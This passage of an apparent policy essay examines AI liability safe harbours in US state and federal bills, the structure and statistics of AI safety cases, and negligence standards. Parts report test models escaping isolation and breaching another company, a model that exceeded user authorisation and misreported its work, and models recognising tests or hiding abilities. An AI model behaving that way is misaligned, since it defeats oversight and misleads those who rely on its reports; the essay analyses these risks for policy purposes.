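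McNerney accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing on April 29, 2025. This first change turned the affirmative defence into a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Admissible evidence that the court "finds is contrary to the presumption" could overcome it. That wording appears to create a vanishing presumption, and it sets no minimum amount of evidence. The presumption also covered only developers, so the hospital lost its protection. Another amendment clarified that certifiers would approve particular models and applications, whereas Ball had proposed that they certify whole companies.

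This one amendment gives the family in the hospital case a nearly ordinary claim, where before they had none. Most of the protection was gone by the spring of 2025, more than a year before the bill became law.

The presumption disappeared later, and it's harder to tell who was responsible. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025. McNerney revived it with amendments in January 2026, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. The Assembly's version then changed five more times between June 16 and August 26. An out-of-date summary on the legislation tracker GovBuddy still describes a new state commission on AI safety, which the bill seems to have gained and then lost. The Assembly passed the final text on August 30 by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted it the same day with no votes against. The governor signed it on September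 9, 2026.

Under the final law, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the state's identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts should weigh compliance in almost exactly this way, though that doesn't show that they drafted the clause.

Under the enacted law, Calder can tell the jury about its audit, and the family can tell the jury about the skipped test. The family might even bring up the audit first. The clause applies if an audit was performed, whether or not the company passed, so a report that listed the missing test as a weakness could hurt Calder badly. The clause also covers defendants who modify or use an AI system, so it applies to the hospital too.

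Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make a company liable. The law also defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which is much narrower than judging an argument that a system is safe enough.

### Connecticut's evidence rule

Connecticut's legislature placed its pilot programme for IVOs in a long consumer protection act. Both chambers passed the act on May 5, 2026, and the governor signed it on June 2, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *List of Bills Passed as of June 6* (2026). LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026) lists votes of 145 to 5 in the House and 35 to 1 in the Senate, but these are a poor measure of support for AI auditing because the act also covers subjects such as baby food and used cars.

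The pilot runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. It is separate from the Connecticut programme for AI users that Holland & Knight described.

Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) makes an IVO's verification admissible in court only if three conditions hold:

- A private party, not the state, has brought the lawsuit.
- The claim is for personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model.
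- The claim relates to a specific harm or risk within the scope that the state approved for that verification.

Calder could therefore show the jury its verification if the approved scope included medication errors, but not if the scope covered only cyberattacks.

A developer also loses the benefit of the rule if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misled the IVO, or failed to take corrective action the IVO required. In the original hospital case, the evidence is admissible because the auditor never asked for the comparison test. It would be inadmissible if the auditor had asked for the test and Calder had put it off.

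These exceptions are awkwardly drafted. The act provides that the whole evidence rule "shall not apply" to a developer that was reckless, misled its IVO or ignored a corrective action. Taken literally, that would remove the limits on the evidence along with the permission to use it, and a reckless developer could argue that the more generous ordinary rules applied instead. The sensible reading is that the exceptions make the evidence inadmissible. The legislature's research office reads them that way in Connecticut OLR's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), and a court would probably agree. The judge may still have to form a view on whether Calder was reckless before the jury hears the case, because judges decide which evidence jurors hear.

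Verification offers no protection in enforcement actions by the Attorney General or state agencies, because evidence of it is inadmissible and can't support any presumption, inference or defence. The act doesn't create a presumption or defence in private lawsuits either.

Developers may be worse off in court with a Connecticut verification than with a private audit that has no official status. Courts can generally hear evidence that bears on a disputed question, so a company accused of carelessness could offer an ordinary consultant's report in many kinds of case. But an IVO's verification is admissible "solely" in private injury and property suits. The pilot's standards are also supposed to cover harms to data privacy, yet a developer facing a private privacy claim couldn't mention that an IVO had verified its model. In injury cases, the rule at least settles one argument about whether the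 jury may hear about the verification.

In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), the Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA) raised related concerns about an earlier version of the pilot. It saw merit in voluntary verification but argued that verification had to "offer real value" to participating companies and that the pilot was not a true legal safe harbour. CBIA is right that "safe harbour" is the wrong label. Because the legal benefit is so small, whether the pilot is worth joining depends on how much customers and insurers care about verification.

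Connecticut will probably learn little about how strong the protection is in court before it has to decide what to do next. The consumer protection department must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, only 15 months after it begins. In that time, an IVO would have to win state approval and verify a model, the model would have to injure someone, and that person's case would have to reach trial.

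### Protection for publishing documents

Other legislators have proposed stronger protection without an auditor, most starkly in Illinois's SB 3444. According to the official summary in Legilist's *SB 3444* (2026), the bill would shield the developer of a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable AI models) from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website, but nobody outside the company would have to judge the protocol adequate.

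According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, the bill waived the requirement for a new protocol if the developer did not reasonably foresee that a model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100m.

The shield covered only critical harms. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists three kinds: an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, at least $1bn in property damage, and the creation of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with AI's help. The family of one dead patient could still sue Calder. But if the same decimal fault killed a patient in each of 100 hospitals, and Calder had built the agent on its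 own frontier model, the families might have no claim, because skipping a test is usually careless rather than reckless.

This is nearly the opposite of Ball's suggestion that protection should stop once the damage passes a threshold such as $500m. The Future of Life Institute's model bill makes developers strictly liable at about the same level of harm. A company that could go bankrupt already avoids paying part of the damages from a catastrophe, and Illinois's SB 3444 would have removed the rest of the deterrent. The case for the Illinois approach would have to be that liability for catastrophes scares companies away from useful work.

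The bill appears to have died. In April 2026 it was still in committee, with no recorded action since February 18, and experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. Illinois instead adopted SB 315, which requires the largest developers to follow published safety frameworks and undergo outside audits. The governor signed it in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, offers a similar trade. Developers would get immunity from civil suits over errors their AI makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical details of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, tell professionals about its known limits and failures, and keep those documents up to date.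 No outside auditor would check any of this. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Congress does not appear to have acted on the bill.

The RISE Act assumes that a trained professional stands between the AI and the client, and can catch the AI's mistakes if the developer is honest about them. That is reasonable for a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion, but it fits the hospital case badly, because Calder's agent edited the records overnight and the nurses had no reason to think that software had chosen the dose. A court would first have to decide whether any professional was "using" the agent. If so, the family would have to seek compensation from the hospital or its staff, even though the mistake was Calder's.

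### What OpenAI has supported

OpenAI's position on safe harbours changed, or at least became clearer, within two months. In April 2026 it backed SB 3444. Wired described this as a shift from opposing bills that would make AI companies liable to supporting one that would shield them (reprinted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*, a column on Illinois politics).

By mid-May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to an article Miller reprinted. She explained that OpenAI had supported the bill as a step towards common national standards and had been "silent" on the safe harbour. That silence was strange, because protection from liability comes first in the bill's official summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315.

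OpenAI repeated the point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated June 2. It wrote that liability rules should keep companies accountable for severe harms and "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility."

The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower shield. SB 3444 was a blanket safe harbour by most standards, but a shield limited to one approved use of one model might not be. However, nothing OpenAI proposes in the blueprint could easily trigger such a shield. OpenAI wants developers to explain why their residual risks are properly managed, which is close to asking for a safety case, and it wants independent auditors to check large developers every year. It also wants a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes and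 could not approve or block a model.

OpenAI also asks Congress to pre-empt, or override, state laws that regulate the same frontier safety risks. The blueprint doesn't specify whether this would include the state tort law under which people sue for injuries. If Congress drafted the override broadly, it could protect developers much as a safe harbour would. Manufacturers of some medical devices already have this kind of protection.

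### Exemption from state law as the reward

In May 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, announced a bill that would explicitly offer pre-emption of state law as an incentive (Liccardo, 2026, *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*). CAISI would define the industry's best safety practices for each category of risk, such as cybersecurity or privacy, and identify the models that meet them. Those models would receive "a safe harbor from liability under state law" for that category. CAISI would raise its standards as developers improved.

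The exemption would protect developers very strongly. Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, so injured people could bring few claims in that category against a developer that earned the exemption. The developer could also avoid conflicting safety rules in 50 states, a benefit Liccardo expects to be large enough to make developers compete to be safest.

The hospital case shows an advantage of grading developers against each other. Calder's rivals all ran the comparison test, which makes Calder look negligent for not running it. If CAISI had noticed this and counted the test as best practice, Calder's agent would not have earned the exemption, and the family could sue. But if CAISI had overlooked the test, the family would have no claim, and a jury could not correct the mistake.

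Liccardo's own argument makes that second outcome hard to dismiss. He opposes conventional regulation partly because nobody can test AI models reliably enough to predict what they will do. CAISI would face the same difficulty in deciding which models are safest, and an error would have larger consequences than under a rule that left the courts open. Comparing models with each other also does nothing about a danger that every developer handles badly. Weil raised the same objection to approval based on best practice.

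### What is in force now

No AI law in force in the United States appears to combine a safety case, an accredited auditor and real protection from lawsuits. California and Connecticut have passed laws that provide for auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), but not for protection from lawsuits, and neither scheme is running yet. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set its criteria for designating IVOs. Connecticut's pilot doesn't require developers to write a safety case. Instead, the IVO proposes an acceptable level of risk and a way to measure it and, once the state approves the proposal, checks models against it. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea, according to Fathom.

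## What a safety case must show

Writing a safety case is harder than passing the kind of check Connecticut plans, because the developer also has to explain why its measurements show that the system is safe enough.

Marlow's safety case for the pharmacy assistant starts with a top claim, which the rest of the case must support. Suppose the claim is that the assistant will seriously harm fewer than one customer in 100,000 a year. The claim applies only under the operating conditions, such as adult customers and a working filter. Marlow can't test the top claim directly, so it splits the claim into sub-claims. One is that the filter catches nearly all questions about combining drugs, and another is that the model answers nearly all the rest correctly.

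A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a filter missed one test question in 2,000. That result is evidence, but to claim that the filter will also miss about one in 2,000 on its website, the developer has to argue that the test questions resemble the ones customers ask. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe an argument as a bridge from what the developer knows to what it claims. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found no such argument in one published example, which rested its claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence. A reviewer of such a case can't tell why the test results should establish the claim.

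A defeater is a fact that would break one of these inferences. If Marlow's testers spelled every drug name correctly and its customers don't, the filter may miss far more than one question in 2,000, even though the test result was accurate. A careful developer lists the defeaters it knows about. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case with a table of defeaters, some still marked open. According to the paper, an open defeater shows where the developer needs more evidence or a better argument, but it doesn't mean the case fails.

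The reviewer should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case, as Buhl and colleagues put it. In a negligence suit, by contrast, the claimant bears the burden of proof.

### Model cards, safety frameworks and compliance audits

A company that wants legal protection might offer a safety document that developers already produce, such as a model card, instead of a safety case. A model card describes how the developer trained the model, what the model is for and how it scored on tests. Readers have to decide for themselves whether the scores are good enough.

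A safety framework is a company's general plan for managing the risks of all its most advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that these plans set out when the company will test its models and under what conditions it will stop developing or releasing them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1bn in losses from a single incident, and sorts models into tiers by how much help they could give someone like a hacker or how much they could do on their own. Because the framework covers models in general, it can't show that a particular model is safe. But it also commits OpenAI to recording why it considers the risks from its models acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. A thorough record of this would come close to a safety case.

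A compliance auditor checks whether a company followed a rule or its own policy. The auditor could truthfully report that Marlow ran every test in its framework on schedule, and the model could still be dangerous because Marlow had set its threshold for danger in the wrong place. A safety case must also justify that threshold. Buhl and colleagues write that it must explain why a developer avoids unacceptable risk by following its framework.

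Calder's hospital agent would probably have passed a compliance audit, because no rule required the comparison test. To write a good safety case, Calder would have had to explain how it knew that the agent wouldn't change a dose, and it might have thought of the test while working that out.

### Arguing that an AI system is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares the main arguments to reasons for believing that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant, in jail, or honest.

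In an inability argument, the developer argues that the system could not do the harm even if someone removed all its restrictions. The developer's testers list ways people could use the model to cause a disaster, then design safer stand-in tasks, such as spotting weaknesses in a practice network. If the model fails those tasks even after training on examples of success, the developer infers that it would fail at the real thing. That inference does not hold if the training didn't reveal an ability the model had, or if criminals are more inventive than the testers. Users can also make a model more capable after release by building better software around it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the model to fail at much easier tasks too, as a margin of safety.

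Leading developers are finding it harder to argue that their models lack dangerous cyber abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the "critical" level of ability (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-defended targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra could do this, but a developer must rule out an ability before it can base a safety case on the model lacking it.

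A developer that accepts its model could do harm can still make a control argument, which says that restrictions, monitoring and security prevent that harm. The developer has to show that neither users nor the model can get round these safeguards, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without them.

Control arguments fail when the safeguards have a gap that nobody noticed. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another AI company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on isolation alone, and describes several layers of protection. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Two safeguards that each miss one attack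 in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but still one in 100 if the same attacks get past both.

A trustworthiness argument claims that the system could do harm but won't. The developer has to show that the model behaves as intended in a wide range of tests and will continue to do so in use. Clymer and colleagues describe several ways this can fail. Real use may differ from the tests, or a rare input that the testers never tried may trigger very bad behaviour. The model may also be behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. In 2024 they expected that developers would need fundamental research advances to rule out the last of these.

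GPT-6.1 Astra failed at an earlier stage. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release it, partly because it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised and partly because of how it reported its work to them. A developer would have little basis for asking an auditor to trust a model with those faults.

Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument, meant for the more distant future, that a credible AI adviser vouches for the system. They thought the AI systems of 2024 were far from credible enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the company's risk assessment.

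A developer can and usually should combine these arguments. The worked case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* builds on an earlier one that relied on inability. The newer case relies heavily on control, so many defeaters that would have refuted an inability argument do less to weaken the newer case.

### A case about a billion-dollar cyberattack

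Suppose Marlow has built a new general-purpose model that is good at hacking and wants to offer it to anyone with an account. The top claim in Marlow's safety case is that releasing the model adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a cyberattack costing $1bn or more.

Two words in that claim need attention before testing starts. "Releasing" excludes whatever the model does beforehand, so a safety case about release wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. "Adds" requires a comparison. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, Marlow can say that its own model adds almost nothing, and the rival can say the same of its model by pointing to Marlow's. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's periodic risk reports are supposed to avoid this problem by candidly describing the total danger,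 even where a model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. The rest of this example assumes that Marlow has to ignore its rivals' models when it makes the comparison.

Marlow divides the chance of 1 in 10,000, or 10 in 100,000, among the routes by which its model could lead to such an attack.

| Route to a $1bn attack | Share of the limit, per year | What Marlow has to show | A possible defeater |
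|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals get help through ordinary accounts | 5 in 100,000 | Safeguards block almost every serious attempt | Criminals find a method that the testers didn't try |
| Someone steals the model and runs it without safeguards | 3 in 100,000 | Theft is very unlikely | An employee helps the thief |
| The model attacks a target without being asked | 1 in 100,000 | It stays within its instructions, and monitoring stops it if it doesn't | It behaved well only because it recognised the tests |
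| A route that nobody has listed | 1 in 100,000 | The search for routes was thorough | An incident fits none of the other rows |

The chance of an attack by any route is at most the sum of the four shares, so if Marlow proves every row, it has proved the top claim. The last row is the hardest to support with evidence, and a developer could easily leave it out. An auditor should also ask how Marlow set the shares, since it could have given the largest ones to the routes it understood least.

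For the first row, Marlow's analysts estimate that groups capable of such an attack will make 500 serious attempts a year to get the model's help. They also estimate that one success in 1,000 would lead to a $1bn attack that would not otherwise have happened. If the safeguards fail on one attempt in 10,000, the yearly chance of an attack by this route is at most:

500 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 in 100,000

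This uses up the row's whole share. Marlow therefore has to show that its safeguards fail less than once in 10,000 attempts.

### What 30,000 clean tests prove

Marlow hires testers to attack the safeguards, and they never succeed. How many failed attacks are enough?

If the safeguards fail with probability *p* on each test, the chance that *n* independent tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Marlow wants the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

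(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left-hand side is almost exactly e^(−*pn*). So *pn* is about −ln 0.05, or roughly 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 1 in 1,000. To lower this upper bound to 1 in 10,000, Marlow needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure in *n* tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so Marlow would need about 47,000 tests in total. If it repaired the safeguard after the failure, it would strictly have to start counting again, because it would be testing a different system.

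A safeguard can also pass its tests by luck. If 20 developers each had a safeguard that failed once in 10,000 attempts on average, about one of them would have no failures in 30,000 tests. A developer that ran several batches of tests and showed its auditor only the one without failures would also be relying on luck.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If Marlow's testers invented 300 attacks and had software reword each one 100 times, they would have 30,000 tests. But if a safeguard that stops one version of an attack nearly always stops the other 99, the true bound is closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000.

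The tests also have to represent what real attackers will do, which is harder to arrange. Attackers keep trying until something works, then tell each other. Clymer and colleagues warn that users may together put more effort into beating a model's safeguards than its testers did. The method works much better for the pharmacy filter, because customers asking about ibuprofen aren't trying to get past it.

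Even if Marlow's tests meet both conditions, they produce a failure rate per attempt, while the top claim covers a year. Marlow needs its analysts' two estimates to convert that rate into a figure for the year. Each row of this table uses the same 30,000 clean tests.

| Serious attempts per year | Successes that lead to a $1bn attack | Upper limit on the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
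| 500 | 1 in 20 | 250 in 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 in 100,000 |

Criminals who use AI agents could easily make 50,000 automated attempts a year, and the limit would then be 100 times the share that Marlow allowed for this route. The answer depends at least as much on two estimates as on the tests, which were the expensive part of the work.

Marlow can't avoid these estimates by waiting for real attacks. By the same 3/*n* rule, it would need about 30,000 years of use without a $1bn attack to establish its top claim from experience alone. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case has a stricter limit, less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Establishing that from experience would take about 30 million years. Any safety case about rare disasters therefore has to rest largely on reasoning about how they would happen.

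### When the tests mislead

Engineers can explain why an aircraft stays in the air. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only one step in the argument for their safety. AI developers don't write their models to a specification. According to Lee and colleagues, they discover what a model can do after training it. An AI safety case therefore has to rely more on tests than an aviation one does, and there are several reasons to trust those tests less.

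Some models can tell when they are being tested. Suppose Marlow's model recognises 90% of its tests, perhaps without Marlow knowing, and refuses to help in those tests only because it recognises them. Then only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean results are evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

A model might recognise test conditions and adjust its behaviour. The defeater table described earlier still marks this possibility as open, and rates it as a serious threat to the inability argument but irrelevant to the control arguments. The second rating is correct only for safeguards that don't depend on the model's cooperation. A safeguard that relies on the model refusing dangerous requests fails if the model refuses only during tests.

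Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that this kind of recognition may be more common than the company believes. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI has recommended that developers track how often it happens and set levels at which they would stop. That is sensible, but it depends on developers being able to detect the recognition.

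Tests of ability have a different weakness. One success proves that a model has a dangerous skill, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. Clymer and colleagues say that careful prompting can greatly improve a model's performance, and that a more advanced model might deliberately hide what it can do. The best check they know is to train the model on the task, but they think researchers don't understand well when that works. In its governance framework, OpenAI rightly treats the result of a one-off ability test as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, but an inability argument needs an upper bound.

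Many tests are also too short. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and counts of how often a model refuses may not reveal how it behaves in real situations. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first, then help after the user rephrases it several times. Kumari adds that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models.

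Feakins and colleagues propose that developers gather evidence from much earlier in development, for example on whether they removed information about weapons from the training data. This evidence would give an auditor something to rely on besides test scores. But it can't replace the tests, because nobody can yet predict a model's abilities from its training data with much confidence.

### How far AI safety cases have come

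The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began researching safety cases in 2024. According to Feakins and colleagues, the institute's researchers have since written a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills and a sketch of a control argument. (The claim that lacked an argument, about novel cyberattacks, comes from the hacking template.) Both documents are guides to how a developer might argue, so nobody could approve a product based on either.

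Anthropic's *Risk Report* goes further because it covers real models. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, contains eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. Claim 3 is that undiscovered, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely" given Anthropic's experience with earlier models, and "unlikely" given its tests of the current ones. The other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely" given Anthropic's experiments with deliberately bad training, and "somewhat unlikely" given its review of how it actually trained the models.

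An auditor would want to know how those four judgments together justify "very unlikely". They can, if each would probably have caught a problem that the others missed. But if a model that hides its aims well would get past all four, they support that conclusion much less. The auditor would also need to know whether "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, especially if a statute sets a numerical threshold.

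In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic committed only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full public review of these reports by outsiders, as thezvi noted.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines did not cover the use of models after training, inside or outside the company.

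On November 18, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but none of these reviewers is an accredited auditor.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further on November 30, proposing that all developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first test would be whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. This would put the burden of proof on the developer before the model exists, much earlier than in Marlow's case.

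In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judged that the September guidelines might not be enough but would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully carried them out. That seems fair. No developer appears to have published a safety case that supports a figure like Marlow's 1 in 10,000, and the problems with testing suggest that none could do so soon without relying heavily on expert estimates.

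### What a statute would have to settle in advance

If an approval will affect lawsuits, the legislature can't let developers decide what they have to prove. Marlow would much rather defend the claim that its model stays below the danger threshold in its own framework than a claim about cyberattacks. A statute should therefore set the safety case's top claim, specifying the kinds of harm, the period, the baseline for judging whether a model "adds" risk, and whether the claim covers training as well as release.

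It should also specify whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole company. A developer that sells ten models, each adding just under a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, could be adding almost a 1 in 1,000 chance per year in total.

The acceptable risk is the most political of these choices. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for worse harms, as in aviation, where regulators use a grid of five levels of severity and five of likelihood. But experts don't agree even roughly on the numbers. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the period of a model's use as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, which might mean thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues' sample limit, for at least 1,000 deaths, is 10,000 times lower. Both figures are only illustrations, but an auditor free to choose between them could approve or reject almost anything. (Whether a risk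 below the limit is also reasonable in the eyes of a court is a separate question.)

Legislators have less reason to be exact about evidence. Clymer and colleagues would turn the guidelines for safety cases into hard standards wherever possible, because standards are more objective. Feakins and colleagues object that fixed standards defeat the purpose of a safety case, which is to let developers argue from the facts of their own system. Their objection is persuasive for AI, because a test written into law in 2026 could be useless by 2028.

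A statute could instead regulate how developers produce and report their evidence. It could require Marlow to disclose every batch of tests, including those with bad results, and to let outsiders design some of the tests. It could also require Marlow to report how often its model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and how hard its testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities. These rules would still make sense after the tests had changed. The statute would also need to specify which changes after release end the approval.

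The last requirement would be an opposing case. Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators review a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Outside experts would write the best argument that the system is dangerous, the two sides would answer each other over several rounds, and the reviewer would decide after reading both. The proposal addresses an old complaint that safety cases leave out important dangers and reviewers don't notice. The inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft raised the same complaint.

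Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of using risk cases alongside safety cases. They report that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Neither point is a strong reason against using both. A developer that stands to gain legal protection has more reason than most to leave things out of its safety case, so its reviewer has more need to see the opposing argument.

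Under OpenAI's September guidelines, another member of staff must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. An internal dissenter is better than none, but still works for the company whose product is at stake. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund outside groups to argue the opposing case, with at least as much expert effort as goes into the safety case.

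Such a group might well have saved the patient in the hospital case. Since its job would have been to find what Calder had left out, it would probably have checked what Calder's rivals did and found the comparison test. If the statute allowed approval only after the developer had answered each objection in writing, Calder would have had to run the test or explain why it wouldn't. A bad explanation would also have helped the family in court, at least under a rule that gave Calder only a presumption of care.

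## Whether an approved safety case proves reasonable care

A safety case can be correct, and an auditor right to approve it, even though the developer was careless towards the person it injured. This is because the safety case addresses the total residual risk, while a negligence suit usually concerns one precaution that the developer didn't take.

Marlow's safety case claims that the pharmacy assistant will seriously harm fewer than one customer in 100,000 a year. Suppose a million people use it, and the questions its filter misses lead to three serious injuries a year. The claim is true, because the limit for a million customers is ten. Ruth Hale is one of the three people injured. Her lawyers discover that a second filter, costing $150,000 a year, would have prevented nine in ten of these injuries. If each injury costs $100,000, the second filter would prevent $270,000 of harm a year,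 and a jury could easily find Marlow careless for not buying it.

Some customers can also face a much higher risk than the average. If all three injured people were among 10,000 customers who take blood thinners, those customers faced a risk of 30 in 100,000, which is 30 times the limit. An average for all customers is little help to the jury, which has to decide how careful Marlow was towards people like Hale.

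### Three standards of acceptable risk

The best-known test of whether a defendant should have taken a precaution is the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore (Hand, 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*). If B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause, the defendant is negligent for not taking it when B is less than P × L. If the precaution would only make the accident less likely, B is compared with the expected harm the precaution would prevent.

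Suppose a safeguard on Marlow's general-purpose model would cut the chance of a $2bn cyberattack by half a percentage point, preventing $10m of expected harm. Under the Hand formula, reasonable care requires the safeguard if it costs $8m but not if it costs $30m.

British safety law requires more. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a statute obliged a mine owner to keep the roof and sides of its underground roads secure. According to the advice charity CASCAIDr (2017), the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and succeeds only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

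Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"* that a company may have to take a precaution even when the cost exceeds the benefit. There is no fixed ratio at which the disproportion becomes gross, but HSE lists rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors use as a starting point. Under these, costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public before they are grossly disproportionate.

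The $30m safeguard costs three times the harm it prevents. Marlow would probably have to buy it if the inspectors considered the risk to the public high, but not if they considered it low.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan records as introduced in July 2026, contains a much weaker standard. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If Marlow's model is worth $5bn to society and has an expected catastrophic cost of $40m, it passes easily without the safeguard. Marlow could leave out 100 safeguards that each cost $8m and prevent $10m of harm. That would add $1bn of expected harm, and the model would still pass.

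| Cost of preventing $10m of expected harm | Hand formula | British duty | FRONTIER Act's test, for a model worth $5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8m | Required | Required | Not required |
| $30m | Not required | Required if the risk to the public is high | Not required |

Comparing total benefits with total risks is a sensible way to decide whether the world is better off with a model, but a poor way to choose precautions, because a very useful model can pass with almost any of them missing. The test also lets benefits to millions of users justify a danger to someone who never used the model. The bill does little damage by adopting this test, since the bill gives developers no defence to lawsuits and leaves generally applicable state law in place. Federal officials could also set stricter minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The test would do damage if a legislature later treated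 passing it as proof of reasonable care.

The British duty would suit a safe harbour much better. A developer that met it would have taken every precaution worth its cost and some that weren't, so it would normally satisfy the Hand formula too. It would also have the burden of justifying each precaution it rejected. (Britain itself now relies mainly on regulators to enforce this standard. The general duties in its 1974 health and safety act don't give injured people a right to sue.)

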